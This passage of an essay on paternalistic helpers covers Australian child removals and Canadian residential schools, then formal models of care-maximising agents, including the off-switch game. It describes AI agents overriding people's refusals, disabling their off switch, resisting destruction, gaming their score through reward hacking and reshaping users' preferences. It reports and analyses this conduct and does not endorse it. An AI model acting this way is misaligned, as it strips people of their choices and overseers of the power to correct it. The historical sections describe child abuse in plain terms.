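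She contrasts the French revolutionaries with the Americans, who stayed within civil law partly because, she thinks, no great misery around them moved them to pity. That is hard to accept about a country with slavery. American law permitted slavery, so the founders' respect for law did not protect the people they enslaved. In Australia and Canada, too, most of the officials who removed children acted legally.

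### The steps they share

Lewis and Arendt describe different helpers, but the helpers reason in much the same way:

1. The future benefit is very large, such as a cured man or a happy people.
2. That benefit has already paid for the pain of getting there, so the pain is no reason to stop.
3. When people resist, this shows what is wrong with them.
4. The helper's conscience is clear.

The third step differs slightly between the writers, but in both cases an objection no longer counts as a reason to stop. Lewis's patient can get out only by being cured or pretending to be, while the revolutionaries took their opponents for hypocrites and traitors rather than sick people.

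A good surgeon may take all of these steps. He decides that the leg has to come off and that the pain is worth it, attributes the patient's thrashing to delirium, and sleeps soundly afterwards. But the patient has usually agreed beforehand, the operation is over in a few hours, and other people can see whether the patient lived. Without such checks, the third step, dismissing resistance as a symptom, is especially dangerous because the best evidence that the helper has made a mistake seems to confirm that the helper was right.

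The earlier test allows overriding someone when (*q* − *p*) × *B* > *c*, where *B* is the benefit and *c* is the loss to the person overridden. The first step makes *B* so large that it outweighs almost any *c*, and the second stops the helper from looking at the pain again. The third lowers *p*, the chance that the person chooses well, because refusing help now counts as choosing badly. None of the steps provides evidence about *q*, the chance that the helper chooses well, so the helper is relying only on a clear conscience.

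The old man's daughter could take all four steps in an afternoon. She thinks that he will be safe for years, that the first few weeks in the nursing home will be the worst, and that he is shouting because he is frightened and confused. She also knows that she loves him. She may be right about all of this, but she would think the same if she were wrong.

### The Australian removals

Lewis's essay appeared in an Australian law journal, where it started a debate with Professor Norval Morris, according to Christianity Today's *Review of Current Religious Thought*. At about that time, a minister in Western Australia could still remove any Aboriginal person without asking a court. *Bringing them Home* (1997), the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's report of a national inquiry, lists powers of this kind in several states, including Western Australia's, which lasted from 1905 to 1954.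 From 1911, the Chief Protector in the Northern Territory could take custody of any Aboriginal person or "half-caste", the period's word for people of mixed descent, if he thought it desirable in that person's interests. From 1915, the Aborigines Protection Board in New South Wales could take any Aboriginal child without a court hearing, although parents could appeal if they knew of the right and could find help. Officials who wanted to remove a white child had to go to court first.

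New South Wales switched to its ordinary child welfare law in 1940, and other states followed. Officials now had to prove neglect, but New South Wales counted children as neglected if they had no fixed abode or slept in the open air. Many Indigenous families were poor because colonists had taken their land. They also could not rely on the benefits that helped poor white families keep their children, since the government did not lift the last restrictions on their social security until 1966.

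All four steps appear in the officials' own writing. In 1909 Thomas Clode, a police inspector at Port Augusta in South Australia, received instructions to commit a number of half-caste children to state care. He objected that their mothers looked after them well, and that Aboriginal parents had "as much love and affection for their children as the white people have". W. G. South, the Protector of Aborigines, answered that such children should go into care "for their own protection and proper up-bringing", and would learn useful occupations there. He saw the parents' opposition only as a failure to understand the benefit, and found it "regrettable that the natives cannot see" how much better off their children would be. But he recommended that for the present officials take only children without proper care.

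In 1944, an inspector in Broome wanted to permanently remove Aboriginal children whose mothers had left them at the hospital or sent them there for treatment, before they could go home. He admitted that this meant "breaking faith with the mothers" but considered it justified, partly because he thought the children would find removal easier after already being away from their mothers for some time. A. O. Neville, Western Australia's Chief Protector from 1915 to 1940, held that "the native must be helped in spite of himself" and that the end would justify the means.

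Clode was not the only critic, and not everyone at the time shared the officials' values. Around 1910 a newspaper editor in Renmark protested to the Protector that a court had sent two boys to an industrial school without telling their parents, although both had jobs with considerate employers. In 1938 a member of Western Australia's parliament described a mother who had lost her sanity after officials took her two children, and asked fellow members to imagine a white woman in her place.

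Nobody knows exactly how many children the officials took, because many records have not survived and others do not show whether a child was Aboriginal. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *National Overview*, the second chapter of *Bringing them Home*, brings together surveys in which people answered questions about their own childhoods.

| Survey | People asked | Share separated in childhood |
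|---|---|---|
| Bourke, New South Wales, 1970s | 320 adults | One in three, for five years or more |
| Kimberley, Western Australia, late 1980s | 600 Aboriginal people | One in four of the elderly, one in seven of the middle-aged |
| Victoria, late 1980s | Aboriginal patients in general practice | 30% |
| National health survey, 1989 | Aboriginal people of all ages | 47%, including time in hospital or juvenile detention |
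| Australian Bureau of Statistics, 1994 | Indigenous people aged 25 and over | 10% |

The inquiry concluded from these surveys that officials had forcibly removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from about 1910 to 1970. The range is wide because the surveys covered different places and defined separation differently. The later surveys also missed many people who had been separated from their families early in the century and had since died. The historian Peter Read counted 5,625 removals in New South Wales alone between 1883 and 1969, but warned that the records he used were incomplete.

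The figures on abuse come from people who gave evidence to the inquiry, so they cannot give a rate for all removed children. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Children's Experiences*, another chapter of the report, 19% of the witnesses who had lived in an institution reported physical assault there. Among those in foster families, 29.6% of the girls and 10% of the boys reported sexual assault, compared with 11.7% and 8.5% in institutions. The inquiry did not ask about sexual assault, so some witnesses who had suffered it probably did not mention it. But people who were badly hurt by removal may have been more likely to come forward.

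In 1935 the New South Wales board told the manager of Kinchela Boys' Home to stop tying boys to fences and trees and hitting them with a stockwhip. Neville dismissed a manager he called "a good man too" for chaining girls to table legs. A woman who had been at Cootamundra Girls' Home in the 1940s described seeing staff whip naked girls strapped to chairs, and asked, "How could this be for my own good? Please tell me."

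Many children lost their families completely. Staff threw away letters to and from their families and told children that their parents didn't care about them or were dead. One girl at a home in Alice Springs in the 1930s had been told her mother was dead. When her mother came to the hills above the home to look for her, the girl said the woman could not be her mother, because she had no black mother. The overview chapter gives no count of deaths, but concludes that hunger and the lack of medical care made people in these places likely to die early.

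In 1940 it came out that an employer had raped a 16-year-old Aboriginal girl whom the state had placed in domestic service. Two medical examinations confirmed the rape. Officials of the Aborigines Protection Board called her a "sexual maniac", and in 1941 she entered a mental hospital, where the authorities kept her for 21 years before deciding that she had no reason to be there. Her confinement closely resembled the kind Lewis had feared, since the officials treated her complaint as a symptom and she had no fixed term to serve.

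Some homes were kinder. Former residents of Colebrook Home in South Australia spoke fondly of the two women who ran it in the 1930s, and of the older girls who looked after the younger ones. Some foster and adoptive parents were loving too. One couple adopted a boy in the 1960s and kept him away from other Aboriginal people to protect him. They later described themselves as "ignorant well-meaning whites".

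### Canada's residential schools

In Canada the usual destination was a boarding school that the federal government funded and a church ran. *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), the summary of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's final report, gives the government's estimate that at least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit students passed through these schools. The churches already ran some schools when the government opened three large ones in the west in 1883 and 1884. The last federally supported schools closed in the late 1990s.

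Under regulations of 1894, attendance at Canada's residential schools was voluntary in principle. But an Indian agent, the government's local official, could send a child aged between six and sixteen to a school if he thought the child lacked proper care or education and the parent was unfit or unwilling to provide for the child's education. Officials with a warrant could break into a house to recover a runaway. From 1920 the government could compel any First Nations child to attend. It never compelled all of them, and in most years more First Nations children went to government day schools than to residential schools.

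In 1892 the Department of Justice advised that a parent's signature on an admission form did not entitle anyone to arrest a truant against the parent's will, yet officials sometimes enforced attendance rules without legal authority well into the next century. In the 1920s students were supposed to leave at 16, but one Indian commissioner refused to let them go until they were 18. He estimated that he turned down about 100 applications a year.

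In an 1878 memorandum to the prime minister, an official proposed teaching Indigenous people farming, cattle-raising and trades so that they could support themselves. When parents kept their children away from the schools, officials said the parents were indifferent to their children's future. The commission concluded that these parents kept their children away because they correctly saw the schools as harsh and dangerous. Albert Southard, a school principal in Saskatchewan, recognised that people could oppose the schools because they understood them. In 1957 he wrote that his school could never have a student council because, in so far as "the Indian" understood the department's policy, "he is against it". Southard still thought that the school should change how the children saw the world.

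From 1891, the government paid the churches a grant for each student, so principals had a reason to accept children who were too young or too sick to attend. Underfunding led to a health crisis in the schools in the early twentieth century. Staff punished children who wet their beds by parading them in front of the other children at breakfast. In 1965, one school locked up runaways, gave them a mattress on the floor and fed them bread and milk.

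By the end of January 2015, a compensation process had received 37,951 claims for injuries from physical and sexual abuse. The commission calculated that this was equal to about 48% of the number of people a separate scheme had recognised as former students, which was 78,748. A claim is not proof of abuse, although the process had resolved 30,939 claims by the end of 2014. The two groups also don't match exactly, because a small number of claimants had never been residential students and the count of former students leaves out those who died before May 2005. Even so, the number of claims is very large, especially compared with the little over 45 criminal convictions of staff that the commission found in the documents it reviewed.

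### Was care only a pretext?

Perhaps these records don't show care turning into cruelty, because care was never the real reason. The Canadian commission came close to this view. It concluded that the government sent children to the schools mainly to break their link with their culture, and that it wanted to escape its legal and financial obligations and gain control of Indigenous land. If every Indigenous person joined the general population, there would be no more reserves or treaties to honour. One official observed that a tribe was unlikely to make serious trouble while its children were "completely under Government control".

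Australian officials had similar motives. In the letter where he wrote of protecting the children, South also warned that they would otherwise become "an increasing burden on the State". Governments wanted people of mixed descent to work instead of drawing rations, and white households wanted cheap servants. Neville expected Aboriginal people of full descent to die out within about a century, and hoped that the rest would merge into the white population. In the nineteenth century, supporters of the first protectorates had hoped that Aboriginal people would settle on reserves and not interfere with the colonists' land claims.

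Officials often named several aims at once, so decisions in which those aims conflicted are better evidence of what mattered to them. One conflict was between educating children and separating them from their families. First Nations leaders never asked for residential schools when they negotiated their treaties, in which the government promised schools or teachers on reserves. Sir John A. Macdonald, the prime minister, objected to schools on reserves in 1883 because a child who went home to his parents would be "simply a savage who can read and write". The children may well have needed schooling, but a local school could have provided it without separating them from their families. Hiding letters and falsely claiming that parents were dead also did nothing to feed, protect or teach a child.

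Governments also usually put saving money ahead of care. Canada spent an average of $180 per residential school student in 1937, when the Manitoba School for the Deaf spent $642.40. Officials had expected the students' labour to pay for the residential schools. In Australia, the Commonwealth spent £1 a year on each Indigenous person in 1938–39, compared with £42 10s on each non-Indigenous pensioner. Ignorance does not explain why so many Aboriginal children grew up in institutions, because an official commission in New South Wales had concluded in 1874 that large institutions harmed children and had recommended placing them with families. White children benefited from that advice long before Aboriginal children did, and institutions remained the main destination for Aboriginal children in most states for another 90 years.

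When protecting children threatened a school's reputation, Canadian officials sometimes protected the school instead. In 1939, police in British Columbia refused to return some runaways to the Kuper Island school because they believed staff were sexually abusing the boys. Indian Affairs officials investigated and found the allegations had merit. To protect the school, the local official then advised the suspects to leave the province, and they escaped prosecution.

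These decisions show that governments cared about other things more than the children's welfare, but not that everyone who spoke of it was lying. South was writing to a subordinate, so he had less reason to pretend than a minister speaking in public, although officials sometimes write with the official record in mind. Neville later wrote that he had felt like apologising to some of the young people he had sent out to work. A minister who gave evidence to the Australian inquiry thought the institutions had failed in their duties to the children, but said that many individuals in them had worked unstintingly to love and care for them.

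Official bodies have disagreed about how to describe the overall aim. Elliott Johnston, who led an earlier royal commission on Aboriginal deaths in custody, believed that governments had adopted the removal policies to preserve a people, not to exterminate it. The Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission, which had researched the question more widely, disagreed. It accepted that the policies often aimed to protect individual children, but found that a principal aim was to eliminate Indigenous cultures as distinct entities. It concluded that this met the definition of genocide in the 1948 convention, which includes forcibly transferring a group's children to another group with intent to destroy the group. It held that believing the children would benefit did not cancel that intent. The Canadian commission used the term "cultural genocide".

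White children suffered in Australian institutions too. The Parliament of Australia's *Treatment and care of children in institutions* (2004) describes repeated, deliberate cruelty, humiliation and deprivation. The committee's terms of reference, given in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* (2004), directed it mainly to children whom the inquiries into Aboriginal children and child migrants had not covered, so the wish to eliminate a culture can't explain what happened to most of them. It seems that such cruelty can occur whenever adults have almost complete control over children and nobody outside the institution listens to them.

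The four steps fit the decision to remove a child and the refusal to listen to her parents, and they may fit some of the harsh discipline. They don't explain why a supervisor raped a child, since he was not trying to help her. But people who believed in the institution's good purpose found it easier to believe him than her. One Australian girl told a priest that her foster father was molesting her, and the priest told her to say ten Hail Marys as penance for telling lies.

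The records are therefore weaker evidence about how a purely benevolent helper would act than they first appear. Much of the suffering came from the desire to take land or save money on children's food, and an agent that wanted only to meet needs would not have those motives. But such an agent could still write South's letter, or argue, as the Broome inspector did, for taking the children while they were already away from their mothers.

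### What the inquiries cannot settle

Both inquiries could establish what officials did and how they justified it at the time, but their findings about what happened inside the homes and schools depend more on memory. The Australian inquiry took evidence from 535 Indigenous people, which the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission acknowledged it could not test as thoroughly as a court would. Some supporting records no longer existed. The Commission looked for independent sources where possible, and minutes such as those about the Kinchela stockwhip support part of the witnesses' testimony.

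Neither inquiry could observe what would have happened to the same children if they had stayed at home. The closest evidence in the Australian report compares Indigenous adults in the 1994 national survey whom officials had taken away with those who had grown up with their families. About 95% of each group had no qualification beyond school, and 31% of those taken away were employed, compared with 33.5% of the others. Those taken away were more likely to describe their health as fair or poor (29.1% compared with 15.4%) and to report more than one arrest in the previous five years (22% compared with 11%).

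The large benefit that officials promised from removal should appear somewhere in these figures, and it doesn't. But the comparison can't show that removal caused the worse health or the arrests, because officials did not choose children at random. They often preferred those with lighter skin, and some of the children came from families in serious trouble. The people taken away were also more likely to live in towns later, which may have affected their income and their dealings with the police. Researchers who study foster care today can sometimes compare removed children with closely similar children who stayed at home, but these inquiries had no such group.

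Some of the Australian children were in danger, and removal may have saved a few of their lives. The inquiry accepted that some removals might have been justifiable in hindsight. It is now almost impossible to tell which ones, because for decades officials could take an Aboriginal child without showing a court that she was in danger. A hearing would have let her parents object and left a record of whether she needed help.

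## Models of an agent that maximises the meeting of needs

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), black robots come to a small town and offer their services for free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", but they disobey whenever an order conflicts with safety. They soon run almost everything, and they forbid any activity that might hurt the person doing it. When people resist, the robots operate on their brains so that they can live happily. The robots' inventor tries to stop them and fails. They operate on him too, and afterwards he says that he is happy.

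These robots want no land and have no budget to protect, so they are a purer case of care than the officials in Australia and Canada. But Williamson could make them do whatever the plot required. In a formal model, the author has to state the agent's goal and beliefs, and its behaviour then follows by calculation. The simplest models use invented numbers, so they are not evidence of how often real helpers behave this way. But they do show which assumptions lead to the behaviour and what would have to change to prevent it.

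### A refusal as evidence

Suppose an agent wants only to meet people's needs, and scores each action by the good or harm it expects. A treatment is worth +10 to someone who needs it and −4 to someone who doesn't. Leaving a person alone is worth 0. The agent thinks a given person has a 0.8 chance of needing the treatment, so before it hears from them, treating them has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2.

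Now the person refuses. The agent knows that people sometimes refuse things they need. Half of those who need this treatment turn it down, compared with 90% of those who don't need it. Out of 100 people:

- 80 need the treatment, and 40 of them refuse;
- 20 do not need it, and 18 of them refuse.

So 40 of the 58 people who refuse need the treatment, and the chance that any one of them needs it is 0.69. The expected value of treating someone who has refused is 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 4, or about 5.7, which is greater than 0, so the agent treats them.

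The agent correctly lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 0.69 in response to the refusal. But it treats the refusal only as evidence about what the person needs. In ordinary life a refusal also withholds permission, and nothing in this agent's goal corresponds to permission.

The agent would stop treating only if the chance of need fell to 4/14, or about 0.29, where treating is no better than doing nothing. A single refusal could lower it that far only if people who didn't need the treatment were more than ten times as likely to refuse as people who did. Four refusals would be enough if each were new evidence, but a man who refuses four times for the same reason has given the agent only one piece of evidence, so insisting doesn't help him.

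A refusal can even count in favour of treatment. Suppose the illness makes people refuse, so that 90% of those who need the treatment turn it down and only half of the others do. The chance that a person needs it then rises from 0.8 to 0.88 after a refusal. Officials reasoned this way when they took parents' opposition as a sign that the parents did not understand. The calculation is correct, so any mistake must be in the refusal rates or the other numbers. An agent that treats everybody will have trouble finding such a mistake, because it never sees how the people who refused would have done without treatment.

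The agent also has no reason to ask, because it will treat the person whatever the answer is. If asking takes any time or effort, the agent does better by not asking.

### Adding a penalty for overriding people

One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the agent's score whenever it overrides a refusal. This penalty is the *c* of the earlier test, the loss a person suffers because somebody else decides. With a penalty of 3, treating someone who refuses is still worth 2.7, so the agent goes ahead, but a penalty of 6 is enough to prevent the treatment.

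The agent stops overriding refusals only for this treatment and this level of confidence, though. If the penalty is *k*, the agent overrides a refusal when the chance of need is above (4 + *k*)/14. With a penalty of 10, it never overrides a refusal of a treatment worth +10, however sure it is. But if the treatment is worth +20, overriding is worth about 2.6 even after the penalty. To rule out overriding altogether, the designer would need a side constraint.

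A penalty can also have an unintended effect. Suppose the penalty for overriding a refusal is 6. If the agent asks everyone and treats only the 42 in 100 who agree, it scores about 3.9 per person. If it treats everyone without asking, nobody has refused, so it incurs no penalty and scores 7.2. The designer can prevent this by penalising treatment without consent. Treating people without asking then scores only 1.2, so the agent asks. But now it benefits from every yes, including one it gets by nagging or hiding the side effects.

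### Raising the score without helping

For an agent that aims only to raise its score, the easiest method may help nobody. It could, for example, change what people want. Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit what is available "adaptive preferences", as when the fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A nursing home resident may ask for a daily walk, hear "not today" for a month, and then say he would rather watch television. He would then count as a success in a satisfaction survey. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises the same worry about an AI assistant, which might have an incentive to make its user's preferences easier to satisfy. He adds that the problem would remain even if the assistant always let people switch it off.

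An agent scored only on serious harm would gain nothing directly by changing people's wishes. It would gain if its score also depended on what people refuse or say they need. Designers would probably add these measures to make the agent more respectful, but this would also give it a reason to change people's wishes.

An agent can also manipulate the measure of needs met. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, retells a story about the economist Joshua Gans, who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet. She began force-feeding her brother water. Christian compares her to an AI agent at OpenAI that was supposed to win a boat race. Its designers had rewarded it for points, so it left the course and circled a harbour indefinitely, collecting power-ups. The girl did worse than waste time, because she created a need in order to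 meet it. Any helper whose score rises with the number of needs it meets has the same incentive. If the score instead falls with each unmet need, the helper can gain by not recording unmet needs.

The agent can also remove whatever leads to low scores. It can take away the old man's ladder, then his stairs and his front-door key, and each removal lowers his risk of a fall. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which Christian also discusses, a Machine looks after everyone in small underground rooms. Infants who seem likely to grow too strong are killed at birth, because they would want trees to climb and could never be happy there. If the score is the average contentment of the living, killing them raises it. Christian concludes that a carer has to accept people as they are, which means changing the care when it doesn't suit them.

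Most human helpers would never consider such things, because they care about much besides the score. The agent in these models cares only about the score, so the models are a better guide to a machine, or to an institution run to meet targets, than to a daughter looking after a parent.

### The off-switch game

Perhaps the agent in the treatment example is too sure of itself. Some AI researchers have proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what is good for people and should treat their decisions as information about it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked this out for a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know for certain what that is. It has three options:

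- act at once, which includes disabling the switch;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore prefers to leave its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human decides perfectly, deferring is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

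Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human misjudges actions, good or bad, with probability *e*. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 3*e* = 7 − 10*e*. This is more than 4, the value of acting without asking her, only if *e* is below 0.3, which is also the chance that the robot is wrong if it acts. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot therefore defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does.

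This test is the same as the earlier one, except that it subtracts nothing for taking over someone's decision. The human has an error rate of *e*, so she is right with probability *p* = 1 − *e*. The robot is right with probability *q* = 0.7 and overrides her when (*q* − *p*) × 10 is greater than 0. The more confident the robot is, the lower the error rate at which it overrides her.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Robot defers only if the human errs less often than |
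|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never, since even a perfect judge only ties |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general version for a robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring is

*σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *C*

Here *r* measures how strongly the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions carry information. The second is what it would lose if she pressed the switch at random. When the robot becomes certain, *σ*² falls to zero and only the second term remains, so the robot defers only if it believes that the human never makes a mistake.

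The treatment example is the same game with a poor judge. Half of the people who needed the treatment turned it down, so following their answers was worth only 3.9, compared with 7.2 for treating everybody. If they had been perfect judges, deferring to them would have been worth 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch. Few people would disagree, but the robot would overrule an old man for the same reason. In the model, the two cases differ only in the numbers, whereas most people think that adults, unlike toddlers, have a right to decide for themselves.

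Designers might try to keep the robot permanently uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants does less good. They also acknowledged that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn in other ways, it might disable its off switch, gather the information it needed, and then decide for itself. Similarly, a daughter who has watched her father for forty years has had many other ways to learn what he is like, and may think she no longer needs to ask him.

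### How deference breaks down

In one of Neth's examples, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5, so the theorem holds, but by only half a point. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear her. If it misheard 2% of her answers, asking would be worth about 39.7, and it would do better to book without asking.

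Neth also questions whether an AI agent would always want to learn. The off-switch result resembles a theorem in decision theory that free information never leaves a rational agent worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid information, because the information might mislead it. Many people would want a careful machine to pay attention to the worst case, but they could then lose the guarantee that it will listen to people.

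Even a perfectly rational human may not get to make the final decision if the human and the AI assistant know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has is old or modern. Each combination is equally likely.

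| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. Even though the user never reasons badly, the pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is worth 1.75, because old code does little damage on the wrong system and the user can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

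Families are often in this position. The daughter knows what the nursing home is like and her father knows what the garden means to him, so neither can work out the best choice alone. But Garber and colleagues' example depends on neither side being able to tell the other everything it has observed. They show that if either could, the better-informed side, which need not be the human, could safely make the whole decision. They also found that partial remedies can backfire, since giving the human more information sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

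### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a long series of orders rather than a single decision. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot does whatever she says. Another uses her past orders to estimate what she cares about and does what seems best by that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else.

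The second robot does better if its estimate is good enough. If someone has ordered black coffee on a hundred mornings, an order for six sugars is probably a mistake. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. As it learns, it comes to obey her only when her order is right. A more erratic human has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but her orders are worse evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn it. Early on, its estimates may therefore be worst for the people whose orders most need correcting.

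These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, in simulations where a handful of numerical features described each possible action. A robot whose model lacked some relevant features obeyed too little, and it could do worse than one that followed every order. If the model had irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the one that always obeyed. It seems much safer for a helper to consider too many possible reasons for a choice than too few.

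The old man's case shows why. If an agent's model of his welfare covers only falls, meals and tablets, and the nursing home is better on all three, then no sensible weighting makes staying at home the best choice. The agent will conclude that he has made a mistake and will treat each further refusal as another one, so if the model leaves out his garden, he cannot add it by refusing. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never carries out an order that its model cannot explain.

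They also suggested a way to detect the problem, which worked in their simulation. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders at the start, ten in the simulation, and checks how often its own model would have led it to do the same. If the two often disagree, it concludes that its model is probably missing something and goes on obeying. Unlike a confident helper, it treats an order that makes no sense as a sign that it has misunderstood before treating it as a sign that the person is wrong. People who disagree with their carers most need this humility from them, though it would also delay help for someone whose orders really are confused.

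### Preserving people's power to choose

When it is hard to know what people need or want, an agent could instead aim to preserve their power to choose for themselves. Researchers call this aim "empowerment". In one common version, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Someone locked in a room has less of it than someone who has the key.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. The assistant completes code only as far as the text is predictable enough, which spares the programmer the routine parts and leaves them the important design decisions. It doesn't try to guess the programmer's goal. A carer could do something similar by washing the old man's dishes and leaving his plans alone. But predictable tasks can matter to people too, and watering the tomatoes at six every evening may be the best part of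 his day.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines power by the number of goals a person could achieve. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty has three bits of power, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit. Outcomes the person can't reliably achieve count for less. When the agent adds up power across people, it gives the most weight to those who have the least, so it can't easily justify giving others more choice by leaving one person helpless.

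Proofs for simple cases show that an agent with this aim would avoid offering people more options than they could handle, and would ask them to confirm before it did something irreversible. If a person makes mistakes 10% of the time and a delay does little harm, the agent would wait for an order and one confirmation before acting. An agent whose only goal was to meet needs would not have this reason to wait.

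The same agent would usually let people pause it, but in most cases it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people have more power with its help and destruction would end that help permanently. In this example, the agent assumes that people will press the button with a fixed probability, so it cannot learn from a press whether it has done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that a robot which treats human decisions as chance events has no positive reason to defer to them. It is unclear how far the result would hold if the agent could learn from the attempt to destroy it.

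Heitzig and Potham also expect the agent to behave in some worrying ways, though they have not proved that it would. It would give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they would probably not use them. It might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. And it might gain more power than it gave, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

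The rule about self-harm brings paternalism back. Suppose the old man has five bits of power at home but an even chance of a fall that would leave him with one, while the nursing home would give him a steady four. On average he has three bits at home, so an agent designed to preserve his power would move him. Heitzig and Potham's measure is also risk-averse, so it would rate his home even lower. The agent would restrict his choices now to protect his later ones. He might reply that he wants to use his freedom to stay in his own house, even at the risk of having less of it later.

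An agent can also give one person power at another's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user. The bystander counted as losing power if its actions had less effect on what happened than they would have had with an assistant that moved at random. They tested four kinds of assistant, each on 100 random layouts. When the assistant tried to increase the user's power, the bystander lost power in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. When the assistant tried to work out the user's goal and help with that, the bystander lost power in 49% to 96% of them.

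The two extreme figures, 27% and 96%, came from the same layouts, in which the assistant could freeze the bystander for three turns. The assistant pursuing the user's goal froze the bystander repeatedly, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the way. The other assistant expected the bystander to move about and had less reason to stop it. The better objective made a large difference but did not solve the problem. In some layouts the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did nothing for the user.

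Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's power. In the 106 layouts where helping only the user had reduced the bystander's power, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Grids of 25 squares are weak evidence about how common such conflicts are in a household or a hospital ward. But they show that an assistant built to help only the user can reduce a bystander's power without being designed to, because its objective doesn't count the bystander's losses. Similarly, a locked door on a dementia ward can protect one resident while confining another who would have been safe outside.

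Christian thinks that good care should help people to look after one another and, where possible, to need less care. Even an agent that maximises people's power might not aim for this, because it could give them great power that they would lose if it left. Heitzig and Potham say that reducing dependence would take a further adjustment. One possibility is to make the agent assume that it may one day break down or turn against people, so that it has a reason to prepare them to manage without it.

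### Should preferences be the target at all?

Most of these models assume that a person has fixed preferences and tries, with occasional mistakes, to satisfy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that people form preferences from their reasons and values, often only when they have to choose. Preferences change with time and context, and some of the things people value cannot be ranked on a single scale. The father may have no settled rate at which he would exchange months of safety for months in his garden, in which case an agent that calculates one has partly made it up.

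People's mistakes also follow patterns, such as fearing losses more than they welcome equal gains, so they shouldn't be treated as random. An agent therefore has to work out both what a person wants and how that person goes wrong, from behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that behaviour isn't enough, because in principle the same choices fit someone who is pursuing their preferences and someone who is systematically defeating them. This is a serious difficulty for the off-switch game, where everything depends on *e*, the human's error rate. The father might refuse because he loves his house or because he cannot imagine a broken hip. If the agent estimates *e* from refusals it already considers mistaken, it will conclude that he makes a lot of mistakes.

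Replacing preferences with needs would not help, because it would bring back the agent from the treatment example, which gave no weight to permission. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant. Such standards can specify what the system should do when someone refuses, without relying on a forecast of how much good the refusal will do.

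But filling a role well can do harm if the role's standards are bad. In 1909 the role of a Protector of Aborigines included taking children from their mothers, and W. G. South seems to have filled it conscientiously. The mothers at Port Augusta had no say in what the role was for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate and agree on its standards.

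## Why helpers may seek status and dependence

Caring about people might make a helper listen to them, but it could also lead the helper to seek status and dependence. The agents in these models calculate what to do for people without feeling anything for them, and perhaps that is what goes wrong. A helper that cared about people as a loving daughter cares about her father might notice when they flinch, and listen without needing a penalty. But people who care also enjoy thanks and admiration, and some come to like being needed.

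### Caring as a safeguard

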